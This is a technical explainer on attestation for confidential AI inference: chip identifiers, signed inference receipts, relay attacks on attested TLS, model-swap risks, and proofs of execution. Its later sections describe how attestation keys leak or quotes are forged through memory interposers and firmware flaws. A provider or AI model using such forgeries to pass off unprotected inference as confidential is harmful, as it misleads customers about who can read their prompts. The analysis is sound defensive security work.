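An identifier can also be matched against an inventory. Intel suggests that a computer maker send its customer a list of Unique Platform IDs, so that the customer's IT department can confirm that each new computer is one it ordered. A repair centre can use the same ID to check that a returned device is the one it sold. A data centre could similarly check CHIP_IDs against a list of its processors. A valid report with a CHIP_ID that isn't on the list would reveal an unlisted processor, but a listed processor that sends no report might be broken, switched off or sold.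 The comparison also depends on the list being accurate, which is why Intel has proposed signed ownership endorsements.

### What it does not support by itself

An identifier cannot answer several questions that matter more to most customers:

- **Which code ran.** The measurement is the evidence for this. A processor keeps its identifier when the operator replaces an honest program with one that records every prompt.
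- **Which AI model ran.** AMD's certificate gives the processor's product name, but the identifier has no connection with the model's weights.
- **Who owns the machine.** Bronk and colleagues point out that Intel's evidence does not identify the platform's owner. Selling an AMD processor doesn't change its CHIP_ID either.
- **Where it is.** A chip has the same identifier before and after someone ships it to another country.
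- **Whether anyone has tampered with it.** An attacker who inserts a device between the processor and its memory doesn't change the processor's identifier.

A quote may contain separate evidence on some of these points, especially the code. That evidence would be just as good without the identifier.

### An example with four quotes

Suppose a provider tells a customer that four separate servers handle her requests. She sends a different nonce to each of the four addresses at the same time. She receives four AMD reports, each signed with a VCEK, and all pass the checks with the expected measurement. The first two reports share CHIP_ID A, the third has B, and the fourth has C. All four have different REPORT_IDs, which AMD uses to identify individual VMs.

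Assuming that nobody has copied the chips' keys, she can draw these conclusions:

| Possible conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three genuine AMD processors signed the four reports | Yes | The reports have three different CHIP_IDs, each backed by a VCEK |
| Four separate servers produced the reports | No, it is false | One processor signed two of them |
| The first two reports came from the same VM | No, it is false | They have different REPORT_IDs |
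| B and C are in different servers | No | One server can hold two processors |
| All four VMs started with the expected code | Yes | The measurements match; the identifiers add nothing |
| Only these three processors handle her requests | No | Other processors may not have received a challenge |
| The provider owns all three processors | No | It could be renting them |
| The processors are in the data centre the provider named | No | The reports contain no location |
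| Nobody has tampered with processor A | No | A physical attack can leave the identifier and measurement unchanged |
| She could recognise processor A next month | Yes, if it sends another report with its identifier | A firmware update changes the VCEK but not the CHIP_ID |

The provider's statement was therefore wrong, but she doesn't know why. The provider may have been dishonest, or it may have counted VMs and called them servers.

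If these were four TDX quotes with PPIDs A, A, B and C, the first two would have come from one platform instance. She could not tell whether the same processor ran both VMs, because that server might have several processors. The quotes with B and C would normally come from different servers, since both servers answered at the same time. If she had collected them a month apart, they could have come from one server before and after a factory reset.

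## Does a valid quote show that this chip computed this answer?

A valid quote does not by itself show that this chip computed this answer. A quote has no field for a prompt or an answer. It describes a machine at one moment, usually before the customer has sent anything, and the answer arrives later over a network that someone else may control. The software inside the TEE can connect the two by creating its own keys, putting them into the quote through the report data, and using them for all later communication with the customer. Even then, the processor's signature covers only the software and its keys, so the customer has to trust the software to have computed the answer on that chip.

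### One exchange, message by message

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a standard receipt for a single answer. It covers Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Suppose the lawyer with the draft contract uses a TDX service that follows AIR and asks the model to list the termination clauses.

The software in the confidential VM first generates two key pairs, one for the encrypted channel and one for signing receipts. Tsyrulnikov forbids any other use of the receipt key, so that a signature made with it can only be a receipt. Five messages follow:

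| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The lawyer's software | A random 32-byte nonce |
| Evidence | The VM | The TDX quote, the two public keys and the other inputs to the report data |
| Prompt | The lawyer's software | The contract and the question, encrypted with keys that only she and the VM can derive |
| Answer | The VM | The list of clauses, encrypted the same way |
| Receipt | The VM | Hashes of the prompt, answer, model and quote, plus the nonce and other details, signed with the receipt key |

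The VM fills the report data with a single hash of all the values it has to cover:

`report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ channel key ‖ receipt key ‖ nonce ‖ other evidence)`

It puts the length of each variable-length input before that input, because otherwise two different sets of inputs could form the same string when joined. The lawyer's software checks the quote, repeats this calculation with the values it received, and sends the prompt only if the result matches.

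The receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and usually takes up less than a kilobyte. These are the fields she can check against something else:

| Field | Content | What she compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| request_hash | Hash of the prompt | The prompt she sent |
| response_hash | Hash of the answer | The answer she received |
| model_hash | Hash identifying the model's files | The hash published for that model |
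| attestation_doc_hash | Hash of the quote | The quote she checked |
| enclave_measurements | MRTD and at least two runtime registers | The same registers in the quote |
| eat_nonce (optional) | Her nonce | The nonce she sent |
| iat | Time when the model finished | Her own clock |
| cti | A unique 16-byte number | Receipts she has already seen |

Tsyrulnikov makes the last two runtime registers optional, although on TDX they usually identify the application. A receipt without them could match the quote without identifying the software that handled the prompt, so the lawyer's software has to require them.

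She can later show the receipt and the quote to a court or an auditor, provided she has kept the exact bytes of the prompt and answer. Phala's *verify signature*, a guide to the receipts that Phala already issues, explains that the hash of a streamed answer includes the technical markers between its pieces, so text copied from the screen would give a different hash.

A signed receipt need not involve a TEE. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes one that the issuer signs with an ordinary published key. The signature stops the issuer from denying what it stated, but it is not evidence of what code produced the statement.

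### Relay and replay

Suppose the report data contained the nonce but not the channel key. An attacker on the network could pass the lawyer's nonce to the genuine VM, collect a valid quote, and return it with the attacker's own channel key. In this relay attack, all her checks would succeed, and she would encrypt the contract with the attacker's key. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that the attacker can then forward the prompt to the real service and return the real answer, so the customer notices nothing. When the report data covers the channel key, the attacker can still pass the quote along but cannot decrypt what she sends.

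Without a nonce, an old quote would stay usable for as long as anyone had the private keys that go with it. Someone who stole those keys through a software bug could keep presenting the quote after the provider fixed the bug. If a nonce is required, the attacker needs a new quote, and the repaired VM will not put the stolen keys into one.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested these checks on a simulated TPM. He put the hash of an output and a fresh nonce into a signed quote, and recorded a measurement for the model in one of the TPM's registers. The verifier accepted the genuine quote and rejected an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce, a quote with a different model measurement, and a forged output presented with a genuine quote. The experiment ran on one workstation, with a made-up value in place of a real model's hash, so it tested the logic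 of the checks but not any hardware.

A quote for every answer would give the tightest link, but Tsyrulnikov notes that software typically attests once, at startup. The receipt then shows that a key belonging to the attested software signed these hashes, but not that the model ran at the time the quote describes. If someone broke into the VM on Tuesday, a quote from Monday wouldn't show it.

### What the formal analyses of attested TLS found

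Most web connections use the TLS protocol. In its opening handshake, the client and server exchange temporary public values and derive shared keys from them, and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds a quote. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden analysed several versions with ProVerif, a program that takes a precise description of a protocol and searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. ProVerif assumes the underlying cryptography is sound.

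*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft. Both replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns what the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any TEE that runs the same software. This does little harm if that TEE is secure, but one compromised TEE anywhere would endanger every client of the protocol.

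The second analysis used ProVerif to test seven ways to tie a quote to a connection when the server produces the quote during the handshake, and found relay attacks on all seven. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Four of the methods put a single value into the report data: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the client's first message, or the server's public key. The other three used combinations.

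This is partly because the quote can't cover the keys that encrypt the prompt, which depend on handshake messages that the server sends after it produces the quote. In slides from April 2026 (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*), Sardar concludes that a quote made during the handshake can at best be tied to the keys for the handshake itself.

These results don't contradict the claim that a channel key in the report data stops a relay, because the attacks on designs that include the server's public key also require the matching private key to leak. Sardar (2026) explains this condition in a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list. A relay against a design that includes only a nonce requires no stolen key.

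The risk of a leak depends on how the key is generated and distributed. A provider may load one long-lived key into many VMs, and then a bug in any of them, or in the system that distributes the key, can expose it. A key generated inside the TEE is safer, but only if the random numbers used to make it are unpredictable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors that could make them return values that weren't random enough while reporting success. A quote containing a key made from such values can still be valid.

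Gu, Chen and colleagues put the same point as a formula. Let T be the key that proves the service's identity, and B the secret that lets the attested software receive the prompt. An attacker who has both can impersonate the service on an ordinary computer:

`T and B → the attacker reads the prompt`

If one long-lived key does both jobs, stealing T also gives the attacker B, and the attestation has added no protection against that theft.

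Sardar's group reported the findings in October 2025 to the vendor Cocos AI, which publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March. In July the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its trial implementation, and the IETF draft was withdrawn. According to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable in September. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay attack, but it had not used formal methods.

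Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also compare their score with the lower scores of several hardware attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score. Manufacturers often leave physical attacks out of their threat models, so a missing score is little evidence of how much damage an attack can do.

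### The proposed fixes

One of Sardar's proposals keeps the quote in the handshake but adds a secret that the client and server share, and changes the message in which the server proves its identity. This would tie the quote to the handshake keys. It may be hard to standardise, because the charter of the IETF's working group on attested TLS rules out changes to existing TLS messages.

The alternative is to attest after the handshake, when the final keys exist. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with an existing TLS extension. Sardar's April slides list no known attacks on this approach, but that doesn't prove that none exist. In the November 2025 minutes of the IETF's SEAT working group, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation has succeeded. If the application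 sends the prompt too early, a check that fails afterwards can't protect it.

Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which deals with this by holding back the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds. The quote covers the temporary value that the server generated for that connection. An attacker who has stolen the server's long-lived key still can't read the traffic, because the temporary secret stays in the VM. Existing applications need no changes. Requests of 1 KB took 57 to 66% less time than with an open-source gateway that puts one encrypted connection inside another. The test server used Hygon's confidential VMs, a Chinese technology, so the figures may differ on Intel or AMD hardware.

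### Which model ran

A secure channel connects the user to the right software, but that software may load its model from a disk the operator controls. The operator could then replace a large model with a cheaper one without changing the measurement. To make such a swap detectable, the software has to hash the weights before using them and put the hash in the receipt or in a runtime register, which appears in the quote.

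*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and uses that hash in every later statement. This avoids rereading many gigabytes for each prompt, but the customer must trust the software not to change the weights in memory afterwards. The hash covers both the base model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour. A further signed statement links the model, the input, the fixed system prompt and the output. A hash of the base model alone would not reveal a change to the adapter or system prompt, either of which could affect the answer.

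Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a model hash doesn't show that the software loaded the hashed weights, let alone ran them. The hashes of the prompt and answer also don't show that the model produced the answer. A program could hash the approved model, send the prompt to another one, and sign a receipt in which every hash is correct. To rule this out, the customer again relies on someone having checked the source code behind the measurement.

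The code may also change the prompt before the model receives it. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designed a record for funding agencies that contains a hash of the applicant's original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text sent to the model, the output, and a measurement of the model and the scoring rules. An auditor can then check whether the cleaning removed anything that mattered. Bicakci adds that the record does not show that the evaluation was fair.

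Tsyrulnikov's receipt leaves out GPU evidence altogether, and he forbids providers from presenting it as proof that the GPU was in confidential mode.

### When the channel ends at a gateway

A valid quote can cover only part of a service. Phala's documentation, for example, states that its attestation report describes the gateway, not the machine that runs each model. The report data contains a hash of the customer's nonce and the gateway's set of public keys. Phala's *compliance and open source* acknowledges that the prompt is unencrypted inside the gateway's TEE, where the customer's connection ends. Customers don't have to trust a gateway like Cohere's in this way, because it forwards text it cannot read.

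The evidence about the model's machine has to come through the gateway. According to Phala's *Receipt*, the gateway logs each stage of a request and signs the log. The example receipt, for a model called GLM-5.3, has hashes of the request as it arrived and the answer as it left. Between them is an entry recording that the gateway verified the upstream machine before using it. Other entries can give the hash of the request as the gateway forwarded it, so a customer can see whether the gateway altered her prompt. The listed fields include the model's name but no hash of its weights.

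The upstream entry also has a session number for looking up the details of that check, which vary between providers. Phala marks each claim as asserted, refuted or unknown, and gives its source, which may be hardware evidence, the verifier's own reasoning or just the operator's word. A customer who reads only "verified" in the receipt won't know which of these sources she is relying on.

### What a chip identifier adds to a receipt

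Tsyrulnikov's receipt doesn't allow a UEID or any other standard hardware identifier, but it doesn't really need one because it contains the hash of the quote. The customer can use the hash to find the quote and read the PPID in its certificate chain. If that PPID matches the one from the quote she checked before sending the prompt, the platform that answered is the one she attested.

When each VM has its own receipt key, she can learn this from the key alone. The identifier becomes useful when keys change or several machines share one. A VM that restarts generates a new receipt key, but she can still recognise the platform by its PPID. If a provider gives the same receipt key to 20 machines, she can't tell from the signature which of them answered. The software could write the chip's identifier into the receipt, so that if the service is honest, she could at least see that it had sent her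 prompt to another machine. But she would have to trust the software to write the correct identifier, whereas the processor's firmware signs the identifier in a report.

A customer who knows beforehand which machine to expect can also use an identifier to detect a diversion. An IETF draft on requirements for attested connections similarly proposes tying the quote to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to the machine.

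Checking the chip identifier doesn't stop a relay attack, because the attacker forwards a genuine quote from the machine the customer expects, and the identifier matches. Only the channel key can reveal the relay. A matching identifier is also no evidence that the chip ran the model, because the software could have forwarded the prompt elsewhere and signed the answer that came back.

### Proof of execution

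Computer scientists have a stronger notion that comes closer to what the customer wants. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, distinguish attestation, which shows what software is on a device, from proof of execution, which shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. It works like this:

1. The verifier sends a challenge and names the function to run, with an input if necessary.
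2. The device runs the function. A small trusted component watches and aborts the run if anything interferes.
3. If the function finishes, the trusted component signs a proof that covers the challenge, the function's code, the input and the output.
4. The verifier accepts the output only if the proof matches all of these.

The proof has to expose four kinds of forgery: made-up output, output from a different device, output from a different model, and output from an incomplete run or other code. With an inference receipt, the program that runs the model also attests to the result. With proof of execution, a separate component attests to it. This component can be much smaller and easier to check than the model's software.

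Kiri and colleagues built their system on a microcontroller, a tiny low-power computer like those used in sensors. The proof and its protections added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a run of about 1.2 seconds. The researchers assume that the trusted component has no bugs and that nobody physically attacks the hardware. Even then, a bug in the inference code could produce a wrong result with a valid proof.

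Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP shows that a particular chip computed a language model's answer, because neither the TDX module nor AMD's secure processor tracks an individual prompt through the VM and onto a GPU. A provider could put a small monitoring component inside the VM, but it would need some way to check work on the GPU.

### Recomputing or proving the answer

A customer who has the model's weights could check the answer by running the prompt again. This takes about as much computation as the first run, and an auditor could do it for a random sample of receipts. But a correct second run may give a different answer. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and Sokolov notes that an exact repeat needs the settings and the internal state of the random number generator. Even with those, GPUs can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally a word. Customers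 also can't rerun the prompt if the company keeps the model's weights secret.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then proves mathematically that the answer follows from those weights and the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. In April 2026, Bicakci called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but that has changed quickly. In November, *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, at 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. That comes to about 20 seconds for 1,000 tokens. The older system zkLLM took 40 to 64 times longer for the same work, although part of the difference comes from Sable's faster GPU. Sable's proofs don't yet hide the weights.

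Proving times still vary widely. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey from the same month, gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. Only two of those systems reported how long the model takes to run without a proof, and they were 10 to 1,000 times slower with one. Proving can take far longer on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

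Methods that need less computation give less certainty. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals only a few values from it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and its security depends on both cryptography and an assumption about how the model's internal values behave.

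A mathematical proof is much better evidence that a particular model produced the answer than a receipt is, because it doesn't depend on the provider's software or on any processor's signing key. But it contains no information about the machine, so the provider could have run the model on any chip in any country. Whoever produced the proof also had to see the prompt. A customer who wants to hide her prompts from the operator would still need a TEE, with a quote that covers the channel key.

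## What is a quote worth if the chip's keys leak?

Someone who copies one genuine chip's signing key can issue quotes under that chip's identifier for any software on any machine. They fill in the measurement the customer expects, copy her nonce, add the hash of their own encryption key and sign the result. The quote passes every check, although no confidential VM exists.

The stolen key does not let the thief read memory on the chip it came from, so the thief has to get customers to connect to a machine the thief controls. That is difficult for an outsider but easy for a dishonest AI provider, which already receives the traffic. With one leaked key, the provider could run its models on ordinary servers, read every prompt and still present valid quotes. A customer who compared the chip identifiers in different quotes might notice that the whole fleet appeared to be one chip.

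On Intel machines the PCK is more useful to a thief than an attestation key, because it can certify any number of new attestation keys. The customer's check on the Quoting Enclave doesn't detect these keys, since the enclave's identity comes from a report that the PCK signs.

### Why the memory encryption leaks information

Intel and AMD servers encrypt a confidential VM's data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, but the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice, so someone watching the memory can see that a value has recurred even though they can't decrypt it directly. Where only a few values are possible, they may be able to work out which ciphertext stands for which value, and then recognize those values when they recur. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai,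 2026) explains that Intel's older SGX for PCs resisted this because its encryption also used an input that changed with every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers to encrypt far more memory, up to 1 TB instead of 512 MB.

### Three attacks from 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data, while Battering RAM changes where the processor reads and writes it. The costs for the first two attacks in the table come from The Hacker News (2025).

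| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Copied an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed memory that SGX was protecting |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Under $1,000 | Copied a PCK from an Intel machine, and other keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

WireTap took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers used the copied key to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep its data private. The network accepted their forged quote and sent them the secret seed that its machines share.

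*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) mattered more for AI services because the attack works on DDR5 memory, which TDX servers use. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, so TEE projects could dismiss the threat as a laboratory exercise. Chuang and colleagues carried out the attack for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but a dishonest operator already has that.

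The Intel machine had the status UpToDate, the best that Intel gives. That status reflects a machine's patches and doesn't show whether a device is attached to its memory. With the copied PCK, the researchers certified their own attestation keys and used them to sign quotes with any contents they chose. Intel's verification procedure rated one of their forged TDX quotes UpToDate even though its measurements were nonsensical.

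On a Zen 5 server, AMD's newest generation at the time, Chuang and colleagues copied signing keys from a standard cryptography library running inside a confidential VM. They did not report copying the VCEK, which AMD's secure processor keeps out of ordinary memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk therefore overstates the result when it credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD. But the key that protects customers' prompts is also in the VM's memory, and an attacker who copied it could impersonate that one service without forging a report.

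The researchers also used dstack, a toolkit associated with Phala for running applications in TDX, to host a programming notebook and a front end for a language model. Both ran without any TEE protection, yet passed attestation with a forged TDX quote and genuine NVIDIA evidence from a GPU in another computer.

### Attacks published in 2026

An attacker who can make genuine hardware sign something false doesn't need to steal its key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on Intel TDX with a device whose parts cost $159, not counting labour and research. The device drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers started their own VM and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate workload. The TDX module then produced a valid report containing the false measurement. Revoking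 stolen keys doesn't stop this attack, because no key has left the chip.

DDRop could also switch another customer's VM into debug mode and copy its memory without changing the VM's attestation status. A stronger memory-integrity setting on Intel processors prevents this, but not the forged measurement.

Some attacks on AMD processors require no physical access. *Fabricked* (USENIX Security 2026) showed that a malicious host could misdirect the secure processor's memory traffic during start-up and then forge attestation reports. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and scheduled firmware fixes for some Zen 5 products. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) described another software-only attack on the internal network that carries this traffic, which also allowed forged reports. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that lets the host read and change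 the memory of a VM that has passed attestation. *SKYFALL*, a later attack, leaks data from confidential VMs but apparently not attestation keys.

The most lasting damage may be to Milan, AMD's first server processors with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from which a Milan chip derives all its VCEKs. AMD designed the VCEK so that control of old firmware would not give an attacker the keys for newer versions. But someone with the root secret can compute the chip's key for any version, including versions AMD has not released yet.

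AMD's replies to Shen and Qin don't solve the problem for customers. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage of the attack as a legacy issue that firmware from 2021 onwards prevents. An AMD expert saw no need to act on the second stage because it depends on the first. But an operator who controls the server can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret, and then present the machine as fully patched. A customer who wants protection from the operator should probably refuse all Milan reports. This is easy because AMD has a separate root certificate for each product line, so the client can remove Milan's.

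### Whose job is physical security?

Intel says the three interposer attacks of 2025 fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to prevent. The encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay (Intel, 2025). Intel says it published these limits in 2021, and it chose not to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public vulnerability database. It did point to a memory-integrity setting on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position and lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel has also said that microcode can't change the memory encryption, so these servers will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

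AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and plans no fix for TEE.fail. It has been less strict about other physical attacks. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026), AMD announced firmware updates against a physical attack on the secure processor, though it still considered the attack out of scope. On Milan, the update did not raise the boot loader's security version number, so a customer has to check a particular bit in the report's PLATFORM_INFO field instead. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, mention another case, a start-up check against one kind of memory tampering, and conclude that AMD has begun to exclude fewer attacks.

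Chuang and colleagues object that many people use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as its quote is valid, and that operator has the motive and the time to attach a device. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar argument about the cloud, where vendors advertise confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. Their attack requires one short visit to the server and then runs entirely in software. They suggest that a technician, a supplier or a government with legal powers over the data centre could arrange such a visit.

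Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that the customer trusts the cloud company to guard the hardware but not to run the hypervisor honestly, even though one company usually does both. One reason to separate the two is that a hacker who takes over a hypervisor remotely, or an administrator who works from home, can't install an interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an engineer at Ritual, adds that a physical attacker in a large data centre would have to get past guards and cameras, and that several people would probably know about the attack.

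The exclusion therefore makes sense for a customer who worries about intruders and individual employees, but not for one who worries about the company itself. Many AI customers have the second worry, especially if a small provider owns the servers. For them, a quote is only as trustworthy as the building's physical security, and it contains no evidence of how secure the building is. Intel more or less concedes this by advising customers to find out how the platforms they rely on are physically protected.

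### Which remedies work?

The remedies for a stolen key differ mainly in whether someone has to notice the theft first.

| Remedy | If someone discovers the theft | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the chip or its certificate | Works for customers who use a current list | Does nothing |
| Requiring a higher patch level | Works if the thief has only the keys for older levels | Works under the same condition |
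| Factory reset of an Intel server | Works once customers refuse the old identifier | Works under the same condition, if the owner resets as a precaution |
| Accepting only listed processors | Works once the owner removes the chip | Works only if the key came from an unlisted chip |

**Revocation.** The manufacturer or the customer can block the chip by its identifier, but only after someone discovers the theft. The thief signs quotes on another computer, so the chip's owner sees nothing unusual. Customers might notice one identifier appearing in two countries at once, or on more VMs than a server could hold, but each customer usually sees only her own quotes. A thief who uses the key sparingly could go unnoticed for years. Once the theft is discovered, someone still has to report it to the manufacturer and wait for it to block the chip. Sakurai argues that an organisation that keeps its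 own list of approved chips can remove one faster.

**Requiring a higher patch level** can defeat a thief even if nobody knows about them. Intel's PCK and AMD's VCEK both depend on the patch level, so a copied key becomes useless when customers stop accepting its level. This doesn't work if the thief has the underlying secret, as in the Milan case, or still has the machine, because they could patch it and repeat the attack. A client that uses Intel's standard patch data may also keep accepting the old level for a year after Intel discloses the flaw.

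Raising the required patch level also burdens honest users. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system that issues signed audit results from inside a TEE, so that customers can reuse them later. When the manufacturer withdraws a patch level, all the results issued under it stop passing, and the auditor has to repeat the audits.

A factory reset gives an Intel server new shared keys and a new identifier, but Intel's certificate for the old PCK remains valid until it expires or Intel revokes it. Until then, a customer who accepts any genuine Intel platform would still accept quotes from a thief who copied the old key. A customer who expects a particular identifier would reject them once the owner tells her the new one.

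**Lists of approved processors.** Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers accept only processors in places known to be physically secure, and report that several blockchain projects have started doing so. This is the best protection against an undetected key theft elsewhere. A thief can put any measurement into a forged quote, but can't change the chip identifier in the manufacturer's certificate, which ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. An attacker who buys a server and extracts its key at home gains nothing, because that server isn't on the list. DDRop fails on an unlisted machine for the same reason.

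The list doesn't help if the key came from a listed processor, or if the operator of a listed machine attacks it. The customer also relies on whoever compiled the list to have checked where each machine was. For a large AI service, the list is still a big improvement, since an attacker would have to reach one of a few thousand guarded machines instead of any vulnerable server in the world.

### Second-hand processors

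A used processor can defeat a list of approved chip identifiers, because its key may have leaked before the new owner installed it. In the Intel developer forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod points out that an attacker could copy the key months or years earlier and use it later. Inspecting the server and locking the rack don't help, because the attacker no longer needs physical access. Once the new owner adds the chip's identifier to the approved list, the old copy of the key becomes useful to the attacker.

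The owner of a TDX server has a fairly good defense against a PCK copied before deployment. Sakurai recommends a factory reset at deployment, which replaces the shared keys that the PCK comes from. If the owner then lists only the new identifier, the copied PCK is useless. The reset may not help if a previous owner also extracted the processor's fused hardware key, but TEE.fail extracted only the PCK.

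The buyer of a used AMD processor can install newer firmware, which gives the chip a new VCEK. This is enough if the previous owner copied only an old VCEK, but not if they extracted the root secret. On Milan, they could have extracted it with software alone, and the buyer can't detect this or replace the secret. An operator who wants customers to trust its quotes should not put used Milan processors on its list.

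New processors carry less risk, but other people still handle them before they reach the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues name tampering during shipping as one way to plant an interposer. An operator can reduce this risk by buying directly from the manufacturer and keeping records of where each machine has been.

### What if the mathematics fails?

All of these remedies assume that a thief has to extract the key from a chip. Quote chains use conventional public-key signatures, which are secure only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Intel's attestation keys use the P-256 elliptic curve, AMD's VCEK uses P-384, and AMD's root and intermediate certificates use 4,096-bit RSA. A large quantum computer could break all three, and so could a sufficiently good mathematical discovery. A customer therefore has reason to ask her provider what it would do if elliptic-curve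 signatures failed.

If they did fail, the damage would be far greater than from TEE.fail. Public keys appear in the certificates that accompany quotes, so an attacker could calculate a listed processor's private key without physical access to it. With a certificate-signing key, the attacker could invent chips and give them any identifier. Approved lists, factory resets, locked data centres and revoking individual chips would offer no protection.

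Old quotes would lose value too. Suppose the lawyer keeps a signed receipt to show a court in ten years. If anyone can forge such signatures by then, the court can't tell her receipt from a later forgery unless she can prove it existed before such forgery was possible. The manufacturers' long-lived certificates don't address this problem.

Replacing the signatures will require new formats. ML-DSA, the main US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, but the signature field is 512 bytes in an AMD report and 64 in Intel's TDX quote. Intel's formats reserve a code for P-384 but not for any post-quantum method, and neither Intel nor AMD seems to have published a date for post-quantum attestation keys. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that AMD plans to build into future GPUs, has included hardware for post-quantum signatures since version 2.0.

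Existing processors might not need replacing. The secrets inside them are random values, not elliptic-curve keys, so Intel and AMD could perhaps write new firmware that derives post-quantum keys from the same secrets, then issue new certificates. But the boot code that verifies a chip's firmware can't be changed. If it accepts only conventional signatures, an attacker who can forge them could load their own firmware and take the new keys as well.

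## Can an identifier show where a chip is and who runs it?

A quote contains no location, and a confidential VM can't reliably find its own, because the operator controls its connection to the network. An identifier lets somebody else fill the gap. If the quote shows that the platform with a certain PPID signed it, and a trustworthy record places that PPID in a certain building, a customer can combine the two:

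`quote from platform X + record that X was at P on date D → the machine is at P`

An identifier can show where a chip is and who runs it only if the record linking it to a site and operator was true on the date given, nobody has moved the machine since, and nobody has copied its key. The hardware provides no evidence of any of this, so the customer has to know who made the record, what they vouched for and when.

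### Google's public registry

Google keeps such records for its TDX hosts in public storage. In the last exercise of Google's tutorial, a program called gceprovenance reads the PPID from the certificate in the quote and downloads the matching file. The sample file's two entries are the host's physical zone, given as "us-central1", and the time on 17 February 2026 when Google last provisioned and verified the host's attestation certificates. Although the file calls it a zone, us-central1 is Google's name for a whole region, so the record doesn't identify a building.

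The same program checks which VM produced the quote. Google puts a hash of the VM's identity into MROWNER, the quote's label for the VM's owner:

`MROWNER = SHA-384(instance ID, project number, zone)`

A quote from another customer's VM on the same host has a different label. But whoever launches a VM chooses its label, so someone with their own TDX server could copy the expected value. Their quote would come with a PPID that isn't in Google's registry, so a customer needs to check both the label and the PPID.

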